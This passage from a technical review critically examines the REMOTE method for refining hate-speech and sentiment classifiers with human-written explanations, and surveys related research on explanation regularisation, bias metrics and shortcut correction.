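| BERT-Large, music to film reviews | 87.7 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 94.4 |
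| RoBERTa-Base, HatEval to Gab | 30.9 | 42.2 | 44.7 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-Base, Stormfront to Gab | 39.6 | 41.7 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa-Base, music to film reviews | 87.5 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 95.1 |

REMOTE beat every baseline in all six rows, and in the six rows for BERT-Base and the BiLSTM. Its margin over the best baseline ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 points. With BERT-Large, it closed about 70% of the gap between the unrefined classifier and full labelling on HatEval, 87% on Stormfront and 39% on film reviews.

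The hate-speech classifiers were still poor. An F1 of 46.1 could mean, for example, that a classifier caught 46% of the hateful posts and that 54% of the posts it flagged were harmless.

Yao and colleagues compared REMOTE with each baseline using t-tests, which estimate how often a difference this large would arise by chance. Of 18 comparisons for BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Base, 13 met the usual standard of p ≤ 0.05. The exceptions were the comparisons with all three baselines for RoBERTa-Base on film reviews, with L2 regularisation for BERT-Large on film reviews, and with distillation for BERT-Large on HatEval (46.1 against 43.3 in the first row of the table, p = 0.096). Five differences remain significant if the threshold is divided by 18, a strict way to allow for multiple comparisons, and four of them are for Stormfront. The evidence is therefore strongest for the move from Stormfront to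 Gab and weakest for film reviews.

REMOTE also had more training text. In the hate-speech tests, the extra text came from random Gab posts that were assumed to be harmless. Annotators spent no time on these posts, and the baselines could have used them too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that both the quality and the quantity of the data contributed to the results.

Yao and colleagues also tried SHOT, a method for adapting a classifier to new data without labels. It made all three BERT-Base classifiers worse, lowering F1 on film reviews from 83.5 to 61.0. The researchers note that SHOT was designed for images, so this result is weak evidence of how REMOTE compares with label-free methods made for text.

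### How much the noisy labels did alone

The BERT-Base experiments separate the effect of the labels from that of the penalties. This table gives target F1 with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Training | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 29.5 ± 2.5 | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 2.5 |
| Noisy labels | 45.1 ± 2.2 | 49.0 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.6 |
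| Noisy labels, L2 regularisation | 46.3 ± 0.2 | 49.9 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 0.6 |
| REMOTE with integrated gradients | 47.2 ± 1.3 | 49.5 ± 1.1 | 87.0 ± 0.7 |
| REMOTE with SOC | 46.6 ± 1.1 | 51.1 ± 1.6 | 87.3 ± 0.1 |

The noisy labels raised F1 on HatEval by 15.6 points, and the penalties raised it by another 1.5 or 2.1, depending on the attribution method. The labels therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. Their share was 77% to 93% on Stormfront and about two thirds or slightly more on film reviews.

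The significance tests that Yao and colleagues report compare REMOTE with baselines that used correct labels. The comparison that would isolate the penalties is between REMOTE and the noisy labels alone. Running the same t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives these approximate p-values:

| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
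| SOC | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Only one of the six p-values is below 0.05. With three runs each, the test could easily miss a real effect of one or two points, so the result doesn't show that the penalties are useless. All six differences are in the right direction.

The paper's repeated measurements are also a reason for caution. When Yao and colleagues tested different penalty weights on Stormfront, a weight of zero gave an F1 of 50.0. That should be the same method as training on noisy labels alone, which scored 49.0 in the main comparison. When they varied the number of HatEval explanations, using all 34 gave an F1 of 48.2, but the main result for the same method is 46.6. These unexplained differences are about as large as the effect of the penalties.

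In the second test, F1 was already 45.6 with only 10 of the 34 explanations, and 46.5 with 30. If each explanation corrected a different fault, F1 should have grown more steadily. It may have risen early because the random posts assumed to be harmless teach the classifier a lot about Gab regardless of what the explanations contain. For Stormfront, F1 grew more steadily, from 44.5 with 10 explanations to 48.0 with 30 and 51.1 with all 40.

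L2 regularisation achieved much of the same improvement without any advice from people. Adding it to the noisy labels raised F1 for HatEval from 45.1 to 46.3, within 0.3 points of REMOTE with SOC. For Stormfront, it did slightly better than REMOTE with integrated gradients. Some of the penalties' benefit may therefore come simply from restraining a network trained on a small, noisy set of labels.

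A good check would be to give REMOTE wrong explanations, for instance by applying the same targets to randomly chosen phrases. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of control for a related penalty in *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026). They trained classifiers for sentiment, hate speech and political stance to concentrate their attention weights on the words that people had marked as reasons. These weights control how much the network draws on each word. They then repeated the training with random words, which often helped just as much, probably because any such penalty adds noise that keeps a network from memorising its training examples.

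The human rationales did help more than random words when the data contained a strong spurious pattern. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in 75% of a set of film reviews so that it revealed the verdict. BERT's F1 on normal reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 without a penalty, 0.57 with a penalty using random words and 0.83 with one using the words people had marked. REMOTE's advice might similarly outperform random advice if the faults it targets are common enough in the test data, but nobody appears to have tested this.

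#### A mix-up in the published figures

A table in the original paper seems to contradict some of these numbers. It compares fine-tuning on correct labels, strict matches and soft matches, but it swaps the HatEval and Stormfront results in every row except the one for the source models. Two other tables in the paper agree with each other and make the error clear. The version that Yao and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same error.

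Correct labels raised the Stormfront classifier's F1 from 42.1 to 45.6, although the table as printed makes it look like a drop to 41.0. For HatEval, correct labels raised F1 to 41.0, compared with 45.1 for strict matches. After this correction, the conclusion that noisy labels helped more than correct ones still holds for both pairs of datasets.

### What the classifiers forgot

Training on new text often makes a classifier worse at the old kind, and the penalties have their clearest benefit in limiting this loss. Before the BERT-Base classifier was adapted from Stormfront to Gab, its F1 on Stormfront was 57.2. This fell to 42.0 after fine-tuning on noisy labels, but only to 49.4 after REMOTE with SOC and 51.4 after REMOTE with integrated gradients. (An appendix gives 47.4 for SOC, which doesn't change the conclusion.) L2 regularisation and distillation, which are designed to preserve the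 old classifier, left it at about 46.5.

For HatEval, source F1 fell from 64.2 to 60.3 with noisy labels alone, but only to 63.2 with SOC, and it did not fall with integrated gradients. In both cases, the differences between REMOTE and the noisy labels are large compared with the standard deviations. Advice such as "the name of a country is not evidence of hate" plausibly applies to the old text as well as the new.

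However, REMOTE sometimes reduced performance on the old text. When it adapted BERT-Large from Stormfront, source F1 fell from 59.5 to 49.0, about as much as with plain fine-tuning on the equal-time labels. With RoBERTa-Base, source F1 held steady for Stormfront but fell from 62.7 to 57.5 for HatEval.

### What the interaction penalty added

To compare the two penalties, Yao and colleagues trained BERT-Base on the refinement advice alone, without noisy labels:

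| Penalty on | HatEval: target F1 | HatEval: FPRD | Stormfront: target F1 | Stormfront: FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source model) | 29.5 ± 2.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 16.0 |
| Attribution scores | 36.8 ± 4.7 | 39.8 | 44.6 ± 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Interaction scores | 31.8 ± 0.5 | 170.7 | 43.2 ± 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Both | 39.9 ± 4.4 | 56.2 | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 12.6 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that both penalties contribute to performance. The average F1 scores are consistent with this, rising by 3.1 points for HatEval and 1.1 for Stormfront when the interaction penalty was added to the attribution penalty. But F1 across the runs with both penalties had standard deviations of 4.4 and 1.4 points, respectively, and t-tests on these figures give p-values above 0.4 for both differences.

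The interaction penalty by itself appears to have raised F1 by 2.3 and 1.1 points. These runs hardly varied, but their starting point is uncertain. The figure of 29.5 is an average over several source models, whereas Yao and colleagues refined only the one with the best F1. The standard deviation was 2.5, so that model could well have had a target F1 of 31 or 32 before refinement, in which case the interaction penalty did not improve F1 on HatEval.

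A small effect wouldn't be surprising because, as described in the previous section, a sentence's attribution and interaction targets can conflict, and most matched sentences had a target for only one phrase or one pair.

The comparison also leaves out the cases that matter most. The researchers did not test the interaction penalty separately in the main version of REMOTE, which includes noisy labels. They also did not test it separately on film reviews, where one would expect it to be most useful, because phrases such as "not good" are common and their meaning depends on the combination of words. So there is very little direct evidence for the feature that most distinguishes REMOTE from earlier penalties.

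### Did the classifiers become less biased?

FPRD concerns false positives, which are harmless texts that the classifier flags as hateful. For each identity term, such as "Muslim" or "women", it takes the false positive rate on texts containing that term and measures the gap to the overall rate:

$$\text{FPRD} = \sum_{t \in T} \big|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\big|$$

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of all harmless texts, but 30% of those that mention Muslims and 4% of those that mention women. The gaps are 20 and 6 percentage points, so FPRD over these two terms is 26. Yao and colleagues calculated FPRD on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, that a program had generated by putting identity terms into templates.

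| | Before | Advice only | Advice and noisy labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, HatEval | 124.3 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 98.0 |
| BERT-Large, Stormfront | 17.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 142.3 |
| RoBERTa-Base, HatEval | 61.6 | 15.9 | 97.8 | 263.2 |
| RoBERTa-Base, Stormfront | 43.8 | 36.7 | 77.5 | 294.0 |
| BERT-Base, HatEval | 115.6 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 333.3 |
| BERT-Base, Stormfront | 16.0 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 115.0 |
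| BiLSTM, HatEval | 115.2 | 69.3 | 7.4 | 124.2 |
| BiLSTM, Stormfront | 157.2 | 18.6 | 65.2 | 323.3 |

The advice by itself lowered FPRD in all eight rows, which is the most consistent result in the paper. This is as one would hope, since the annotators had told the classifier to stop treating the names of groups as signs of hate. However, the rows are not independent confirmations, because they share only two sets of explanations.

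Adding noisy labels raised FPRD in five rows, and in three of them (both RoBERTa-Base classifiers and BERT-Base for Stormfront) it ended higher than before any refinement. Yao and colleagues write that REMOTE "mitigates unintended bias", which is true of BERT-Large but not of RoBERTa-Base with the version of REMOTE they recommend. A fairer claim is that REMOTE was less biased than training on all the correct labels, which gave a higher FPRD in every row.

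FPRD also seems very unstable. For RoBERTa-Base, switching from strict to soft matching for the noisy labels lowered FPRD from 97.8 to 8.6 for HatEval and from 77.5 to 19.2 for Stormfront, although soft matching found only 41 more posts in each case and target F1 barely changed. FPRD also varied widely with the attribution method. For BERT-Base transferred from HatEval, it was 49.0 with SOC and 129.5 with integrated gradients, which is worse than the 80.2 for noisy labels without any advice. For Stormfront, integrated gradients did better, with 12.8 against 34.6. Yao and colleagues give no standard deviations for FPRD, so it's impossible to tell which of these differences would persist in repeated experiments.

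A poor classifier can also have a low FPRD. One that flags nothing, or everything, has the same false positive rate for every group and therefore an FPRD of zero. BERT-Large's FPRD of 0.5 could mean that the classifier treated all groups alike while still detecting abuse, or that it flagged hardly any of the template sentences. The overall false positive rate and the share of toxic sentences detected would distinguish these two cases.

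#### The interaction penalty and bias

The interaction penalty seems to have made bias worse. In the earlier table of the two penalties, adding it to the attribution penalty raised FPRD from 39.8 to 56.2 for HatEval and from 7.2 to 12.6 for Stormfront. Used alone, it raised FPRD from 115.6 to 170.7 for HatEval but lowered it from 16.0 to 8.5 for Stormfront. Yao and colleagues say that both penalties help reduce bias, but the interaction penalty did so only when used alone on the Stormfront classifier.

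These differences may be accidental, given how unstable FPRD is, but the explanations could also plausibly have caused them. An annotator who asks for a stronger interaction between "Sweden" and "failure" wants the name of a group to count for more in certain contexts. If the classifier learns those contexts too broadly, it will flag harmless sentences that mention the group along with some negative word.

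Yao and colleagues separately tested the annotators' explanations for posts labelled as harmless, again with advice but no noisy labels. For HatEval, these explanations raised FPRD to 175.3, compared with 56.2 for explanations of hateful posts and 173.0 for both kinds together. This result is harder to explain, because explanations of harmless posts seem like the natural way to teach a classifier that a group's name is no sign of hate. F1 was 32.1 with the explanations of harmless posts, 39.9 with those of hateful posts and 35.7 with both. Yao and colleagues therefore left the explanations of harmless posts out of their other hate-speech experiments. For Stormfront, these explanations lowered FPRD from 16.0 to 9.0 but improved F1 less than the others did.

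### Labels and labour outside the 80 minutes

Yao and colleagues present REMOTE as a way to adapt a classifier with very little annotation, 80 minutes for HatEval. But they also used a labelled development set to set the soft-matching thresholds, choose the learning rate and the weight of the penalties, and decide when to stop training. Labelling its 2,766 Gab posts at 12 seconds each would take more than nine hours. The 872 film-review sentences would take about an hour to label, compared with the 15 minutes spent on explanations.

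The researchers used the same development set for the baselines and tried more settings for them than for REMOTE, so this doesn't tilt the comparison in REMOTE's favour. But it limits what the comparison shows, because someone with only 80 minutes could not tune either method this way. An obvious missing baseline is a classifier trained on most of the nine hours' worth of labels, which would have about seven times as many labels as the equal-time baselines.

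The 80 minutes also seem to leave out some of the work on the explanations. At the paper's average speeds, labelling 212 posts and inspecting their heat-maps takes about 60 minutes, and writing 34 explanations takes another 14. That leaves little time for the two other annotators who had to check each explanation, and the total doesn't include the researchers' repairs to the parser's lexicon.

The three students who wrote the explanations fully agreed more than 90% of the time. This is a good sign for the quality of their explanations, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on who writes them. The reported standard deviations of one or two points don't measure this either, because every run used the same explanations and source model. A new set of explanations from three other people could change the results by more than that.

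### Has anyone repeated or extended the experiments?

No later published study appears to have replicated REMOTE, reused its explanations or tested its interaction penalty again. The researchers released their code and data, but not the list of hateful words that their matching software used, because the list's licence didn't allow it. Anyone repeating the hate-speech experiments would have to obtain that list separately.

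The closest successors come from the same laboratory and keep only the simpler half of the method. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) replaces the written explanations with clicks. A user sees the words that a classifier relied on, clicks one and chooses whether it should count. The software turns the choice into a target of 1 or 0, as in REMOTE, and retrains the classifier. A user can apply a correction to one sentence or to every sentence containing the word. However, users cannot state a condition such as "only when it modifies a negative word", and the method has no penalty on interactions.

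Lee and colleagues tested the clicks on sentiment by simulating them from rationales that people had already marked in film-review snippets. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to about 94% on longer film reviews, and from 89.0% to between 91.8% and 94.4% on restaurant reviews. For hate speech, they used a penalty to discourage a classifier trained on Stormfront from relying on the names of identity groups. They tried six versions of the penalty, which differed in the loss function and in whether they applied it to correct predictions, incorrect ones or both. Accuracy on Gab was originally 64.5%. Two versions raised it, to at most 67.9%, and four lowered it, to as little as 59.3%.

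The Gab and HatEval figures in XMD may be swapped. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, trained the same type of network on the same Stormfront data and found an accuracy of 89.4% on Gab and 63.7% on HatEval. XMD reports almost exactly the reverse, 64.5% on Gab and 88.2% on HatEval. The higher figure is more plausible for Gab, where about ten posts in eleven are harmless and a classifier can score about 91% by never flagging anything. If the figures are swapped, accuracy on Gab in XMD started at 88.2% and ended between 86.3% and 90.1%. The results are mixed whether or not they are swapped.

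ER-Test is more useful on the question of bias, because Joshi and colleagues report how much FPRD varied over three runs. They also told the classifier to ignore the names of groups, using five different penalties. These are the results on Gab posts (FPRD is on a smaller scale here than in REMOTE, so the two sets of figures are not comparable):

| Penalty | Accuracy on Gab | FPRD on Gab |
|---|---|---|
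| None | 89.4% | 1.09 ± 0.12 |
| Squared gap, as in REMOTE | 88.2% | 1.50 ± 0.10 |
| Absolute gap | 88.1% | 1.43 ± 0.24 |
| Huber loss (a mix of the two) | 87.8% | 1.84 ± 0.34 |
| Cross-entropy | 89.0% | 1.36 ± 0.58 |
| Order loss | 92.8% | 0.59 ± 0.25 |

Four of the five penalties increased the bias they were meant to reduce, and the increase for the squared gap is well outside the variation between runs. The same four also gave a higher FPRD than no penalty on HatEval and on Stormfront itself. Only the order loss lowered FPRD on all three datasets. This loss requires only that words marked as important score higher than words marked as unimportant, without setting target values.

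The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference, so this is weaker evidence against REMOTE's attribution penalty than it seems. Joshi and colleagues marked the names of groups as unimportant and *every* other word as important, so the squared penalty pushed words such as "the" and "today" towards a high score. Such crude instructions do less harm under the order loss. REMOTE sets targets only for phrases named in a rule, and annotators had looked at those phrases in context. If that is why its advice lowered FPRD while the word list raised it, the result supports having people write explanations, even if the interaction penalty adds nothing. A direct test would apply both kinds of advice to the same classifier.

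Even a successful correction may not generalise far beyond the phrases that people describe. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues studied hate-speech models trained on labels for parts of a sentence, such as "artists" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The models had trouble separating the meaning of each label from the surrounding words and did especially badly on combinations of expressions unlike those in their training data. REMOTE's rules are supposed to cover new combinations, because "X modifies Y" can apply to any group and any insult. But its test scores are averages over all Gab posts. Scoring posts with familiar and new pairings separately would show whether the classifiers had learned the relation or only the pairs that the rules matched.

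## Does constraining a model's explanations change what it relies on?

Explanation regularisation uses a penalty to move a model's attribution or interaction scores towards what people say they should be. Better scores are supposed to mean that the model relies on better features and so makes fewer mistakes on new data. The main results for REMOTE cover F1 and bias on new text, but they don't show whether the classifiers achieved those results by relying on different features.

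Reliance is how much the output would change if a feature changed, and attribution scores only estimate it. Training could therefore bring the scores closer to people's explanations without changing what the model relies on. An explanation loss rewards only what researchers call plausibility, which is how well the scores agree with people's rationales. It does not reward faithfulness, which is how accurately the scores describe how the model reaches its answer. Even if training does change reliance as intended, the model may not improve. A classifier might come to rely on exactly the words that annotators highlighted and get worse, because the annotators left out other useful evidence.

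### Scores that the penalty does not touch

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested both links for single words. They trained classifiers with a penalty on one attribution method's scores, then examined the classifiers with other attribution methods. If a classifier has come to rely on the highlighted words, the other methods should also show the change.

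Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all the classifiers from the same pre-trained model, a version of RoBERTa for long texts. They trained on single sentences from film reviews, with rationales they derived using a heuristic, and repeated each kind of training with 15 random seeds. They then tested the classifiers on other text, including full-length film reviews and reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

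They penalised three kinds of score. Top-layer attention uses only the last layer's attention weights. Attention rollout combines these weights across all layers, and input-times-gradient multiplies each word's value by the output's sensitivity to it. They used three other methods, ALTI and two versions of DecompX, only as checks. DecompX follows each word's contribution through the whole network.

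The table gives agreement with the rationales as the percentage chance that a word inside the rationale scores higher than a word outside it, so 50 is no better than guessing. The DecompX version here includes the final classification layer. The last column is F1 on full-length film reviews.

| Penalised score | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
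| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 ± 2.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 92.7 ± 2.7 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 | 91.1 ± 3.4 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 90.6 ± 4.8 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 89.6 ± 2.7 |
| Input × gradient, forced | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 ± 15.1 |

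Penalising top-layer attention more than doubled agreement on that measure, from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement on ALTI rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 and agreement on DecompX did not change. When Ferreira and colleagues computed agreement layer by layer, only the top layer had changed. This makes sense because by the last layer, each word's position already contains information from the rest of the sentence. A classifier can therefore put its final attention on the position of "dull" and still base its answer on other words.

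Rollout and input-times-gradient cover the whole network, so they are harder to satisfy in this way. But the ordinary penalty hardly changed them, even when applied to them directly. One reason is that the researchers, like most people who use these methods, chose the training settings that gave the best classification, and those settings allowed a high explanation loss. Training on the explanation loss alone brought agreement on the penalised score to between 84 and 89 for all three methods, so high agreement was possible.

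They therefore tried forcing it, by turning the penalty into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, and the bound $b$ is close to the lowest explanation loss the network can reach. Constraining rollout explanations appeared to change what the classifier relied on, judging by the other explanation methods. The DecompX score rose from 58.5 to 76.9, and the ALTI score from 59.0 to 87.9. But F1 fell on full-length reviews, and also on new sentences similar to the training data (from 94.4 to 91.1). Constraining input-times-gradient explanations lowered F1 on full-length reviews to 75.8 on average, with very large differences between seeds.

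The classifier that did best on unfamiliar text showed little sign of relying more on the highlighted words, and the classifiers that clearly relied on them more did worse. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the link between explanation regularisation and reliance on plausible words, and that greater reliance does not seem to be what improves results on new text. They also found that agreement with rationales did not predict which runs would do well on other datasets. The gains from the ordinary penalty were small (0.7 points or less) outside full-length film reviews and came mostly from fewer seeds turning out badly.

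The evidence is stronger for the first link than for the second. Forcing the explanation loss almost to its minimum makes a classifier depend heavily on whatever the heuristic marked. A moderate shift might still help, and Ferreira and colleagues call for research into how much is desirable. They note that they used one pre-trained model and one task, that few datasets have rationales, and that ALTI and DecompX could not process the longest reviews. They doubt that other tasks would behave differently, but they did not test any.

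REMOTE's scores come from changes in the final output or from gradients through the whole network, so its classifiers could not satisfy the penalty by rearranging the last layer. The rows for rollout and input-times-gradient are therefore a better comparison for REMOTE, and they suggest that a light penalty on a whole-network score may change that score very little.

### Wrong explanations that help as much as right ones

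If reliance on the right features doesn't explain the gains, they need another explanation. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a possible one in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about photographs. They used a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For instance, a model that has learned to answer "tennis" whenever someone asks about a sport would do badly if most of the test photographs showed other sports.

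Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train the model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant to the question. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions, inverting the human importance scores in one version and drawing them at random in two others.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
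|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between training on right and wrong regions were not statistically significant, and models trained on different regions mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, with an overlap of about 90%. Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation. The penalties lowered training accuracy from 84% to between 70% and 76%, so the models relied less on the usual answers. That helps only if the usual answers are wrong at test time. On a version of the dataset where the usual answers stay right, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

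To check this explanation, they replaced the regions with a crude penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, this penalty gave 48.9%, about as good as either method.

Training on the human regions somewhat changed what the models responded to. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Both figures were higher than after training on wrong regions, but they may exaggerate the change because they use the same sensitivity scores that training had adjusted. Even if the change was real, it brought no extra accuracy.

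#### When the right regions do matter

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, took this criticism as their starting point and looked for a kind of supervision that would stop working when the annotations were random. They combined five terms:

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}}+\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

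The first term is the ordinary task loss. The sufficiency term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$, trains the model to answer correctly from only the regions that people marked as important. The uncertainty term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}}$, trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when given only unimportant regions. The last two terms act on the model's attribution scores. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ aligns them with the human scores, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ pushes the scores of unimportant regions to zero.

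Together these terms raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted test data, by up to 4.7 points on shifted data in one benchmark, and random annotations did not produce the same improvement. The sufficiency and uncertainty terms specify how the model should answer when part of the image is missing, so it can't satisfy them by changing its attribution scores alone.

Ying and colleagues also found that individual predictions with plausible explanations were more accurate only when the explanations were also faithful. This fits Ferreira and colleagues' result for top-layer attention, where explanations became more plausible without any sign of being faithful. Ying and colleagues' finding is a correlation, though, and questions that are easy for the model might have both better explanations and better answers.

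They also measured "right reasons" in several ways on familiar data, for example by how little the model's answer changed when unimportant regions changed. None of these measures predicted accuracy on shifted data better than ordinary accuracy on familiar data did, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to certify a model by its explanations.

In the punctuation experiment on text by Herrewijnen and colleagues, human rationales clearly beat random words only when the data contained a strong spurious pattern, which suggests a second condition. Together with *VisFIS*, the experiment suggests that correct explanations are worth the effort when the penalty affects the model's actual behaviour and the training data contain a fault the explanations can correct. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites a more recent result in which guiding models with rationales did not necessarily improve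 classification on other kinds of text.

### Image classifiers with a known fault

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods on three datasets with visible faults: Decoy MNIST, whose digits have a misleading square in one corner, a similar set of clothing pictures, and skin lesion images with coloured patches. The table shows results for four of the methods. "Counterexamples" adds edited copies of the training images instead of changing the loss. The last two columns show how many points each method gained on the digits with correct feedback and with arbitrary feedback.

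| Method | Digits | Clothes | Skin lesions | Gain, correct | Gain, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | | |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | +19.9 | +3.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | +18.2 | +17.8 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | +20.0 | +0.3 |

The gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced restored accuracy on digits to what a network achieves without any misleading squares. Arbitrary feedback gave only a small fraction of that gain. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of heat-map highlighted the square. The figure fell from 23.1% to zero for the gradients that the penalty acts on. It also fell from 38.7% to 13.3% and from 59.8% to 32.1% for two methods the penalty does not use, which is evidence that the network itself had changed. So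 when the fault is a single feature in a known place, constraining a network's explanations can change what it relies on.

CDEP, the penalty on groups of features that Rieger and colleagues introduced, did almost as well with arbitrary feedback as with correct feedback on the digit images. On the clothing images, arbitrary feedback gave about two thirds of the gain from correct feedback (12.2 points against 18.4). Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this check and that its reliability is doubtful. This does not invalidate the original experiments, but they lacked this control, so some of CDEP's gains there could also have come from general regularisation.

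CDEP had another problem, which is relevant to REMOTE because REMOTE corrects classifiers after they have learned a fault. When the researchers trained a network normally for 50 passes through the digits before switching the correction on, the network recovered with most methods, but not with CDEP or one other.

None of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin lesions, but heat-maps suggested that several of them had reduced the network's reliance on the patches. The results for CDEP depended on the heat-map method. With one, the highlighting of the patches fell from 35.2% to 5.4%, and with another it rose slightly, from 63.6% to 67.4%. Friedrich and colleagues treat the lower figures as proof that the corrections worked even without a gain in accuracy. This interpretation is generous, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heat-maps are poor evidence of whether a network relies on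 a feature.

Average accuracy is not a sensitive test either. If patches are as common among harmless lesions in the test images as in the training images, using them doesn't lower a network's average accuracy. Rieger and colleagues reported a small improvement with CDEP on a similar collection, but they measured F1, not accuracy. The corrected networks also had another fault. After the gradient penalty discouraged one network from using patches, its heat-map highlighted the dark corners that some images have.

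### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

A behavioural test avoids arguments about heat-maps. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran one in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, using a direct ancestor of REMOTE's penalty (two researchers worked on both). They trained BERT to detect hate speech and added the same kind of squared penalty on SOC scores, with weight α. The target is zero for every group name on a fixed list, so no annotator looks at individual posts. The list has 25 words for posts from Gab and 10 for Stormfront, including words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black".

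For the test, they collected New York Times articles that contain the same words. They assumed that these articles contain no hate speech except in quotations, so any article that the classifier flags counts as a false alarm. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on text from which they had deleted the group names, and one with a penalty on plain occlusion scores. These are the results for training on Gab, averaged over ten runs:

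| Training | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | Articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8% ± 4.8 |
| Group names deleted | 60.1% | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8% ± 3.8 |
| Occlusion penalty | 69.7% | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4% ± 4.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 5.0 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1% ± 2.6 |

With the stronger SOC penalty, false alarms fell from 22% of the articles to 10%, and F1 on Gab hardly changed. The drop in false alarms is far too large for variation between runs to explain, so it is good evidence that the penalty altered the classifier's behaviour towards the listed words. It does not show what happened to group names outside the list, because the researchers used the same words to select the articles.

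Deleting the names reduced false alarms as much, but the classifier missed more hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the SOC penalty does better because SOC averages over a word's surroundings, so the classifier can still use a group's name in combination with its context. But occlusion includes whatever a word contributes together with its neighbours, so the occlusion penalty should discourage such combinations, yet recall was just as high. The advantage over deletion may come simply from leaving the words in the text. F1 was lower with the occlusion penalty because the classifier flagged more harmless posts.

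Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average SOC score. "Muslim" dropped by 1,855 places, while "blamed" rose by 294 and "poisoned" by 357. The penalised words were expected to fall, but their fall can't fully explain these rises, because removing 25 words from the top of a list lifts the others by at most 25 places. Retraining alone also reshuffles such a list, though, and they don't report by how much.

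#### An attempt to reproduce the results

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments using the published code. They say that they confirmed the improvements on Stormfront but not the main claim about Gab, which was that the SOC penalty has higher recall than deletion. Their own figures suggest almost the opposite:

| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
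| Gab: recall, names deleted | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Gab: recall, SOC penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Gab: articles passed, ordinary | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Gab: articles passed, SOC penalty (α = 0.1) | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Stormfront: articles passed, ordinary | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Stormfront: articles passed, SOC penalty (α = 1) | 95.4% | 90.9% |

On Gab, every score in these rows is lower than in the original study, but the gap in recall between the penalty and deletion is slightly larger (10 points instead of 9). The penalty also reduced false alarms by a similar amount. On Stormfront, the penalty produced slightly more false alarms than ordinary training. The reproduction does not include the stronger penalty on Gab, which gave the original study its clearest result.

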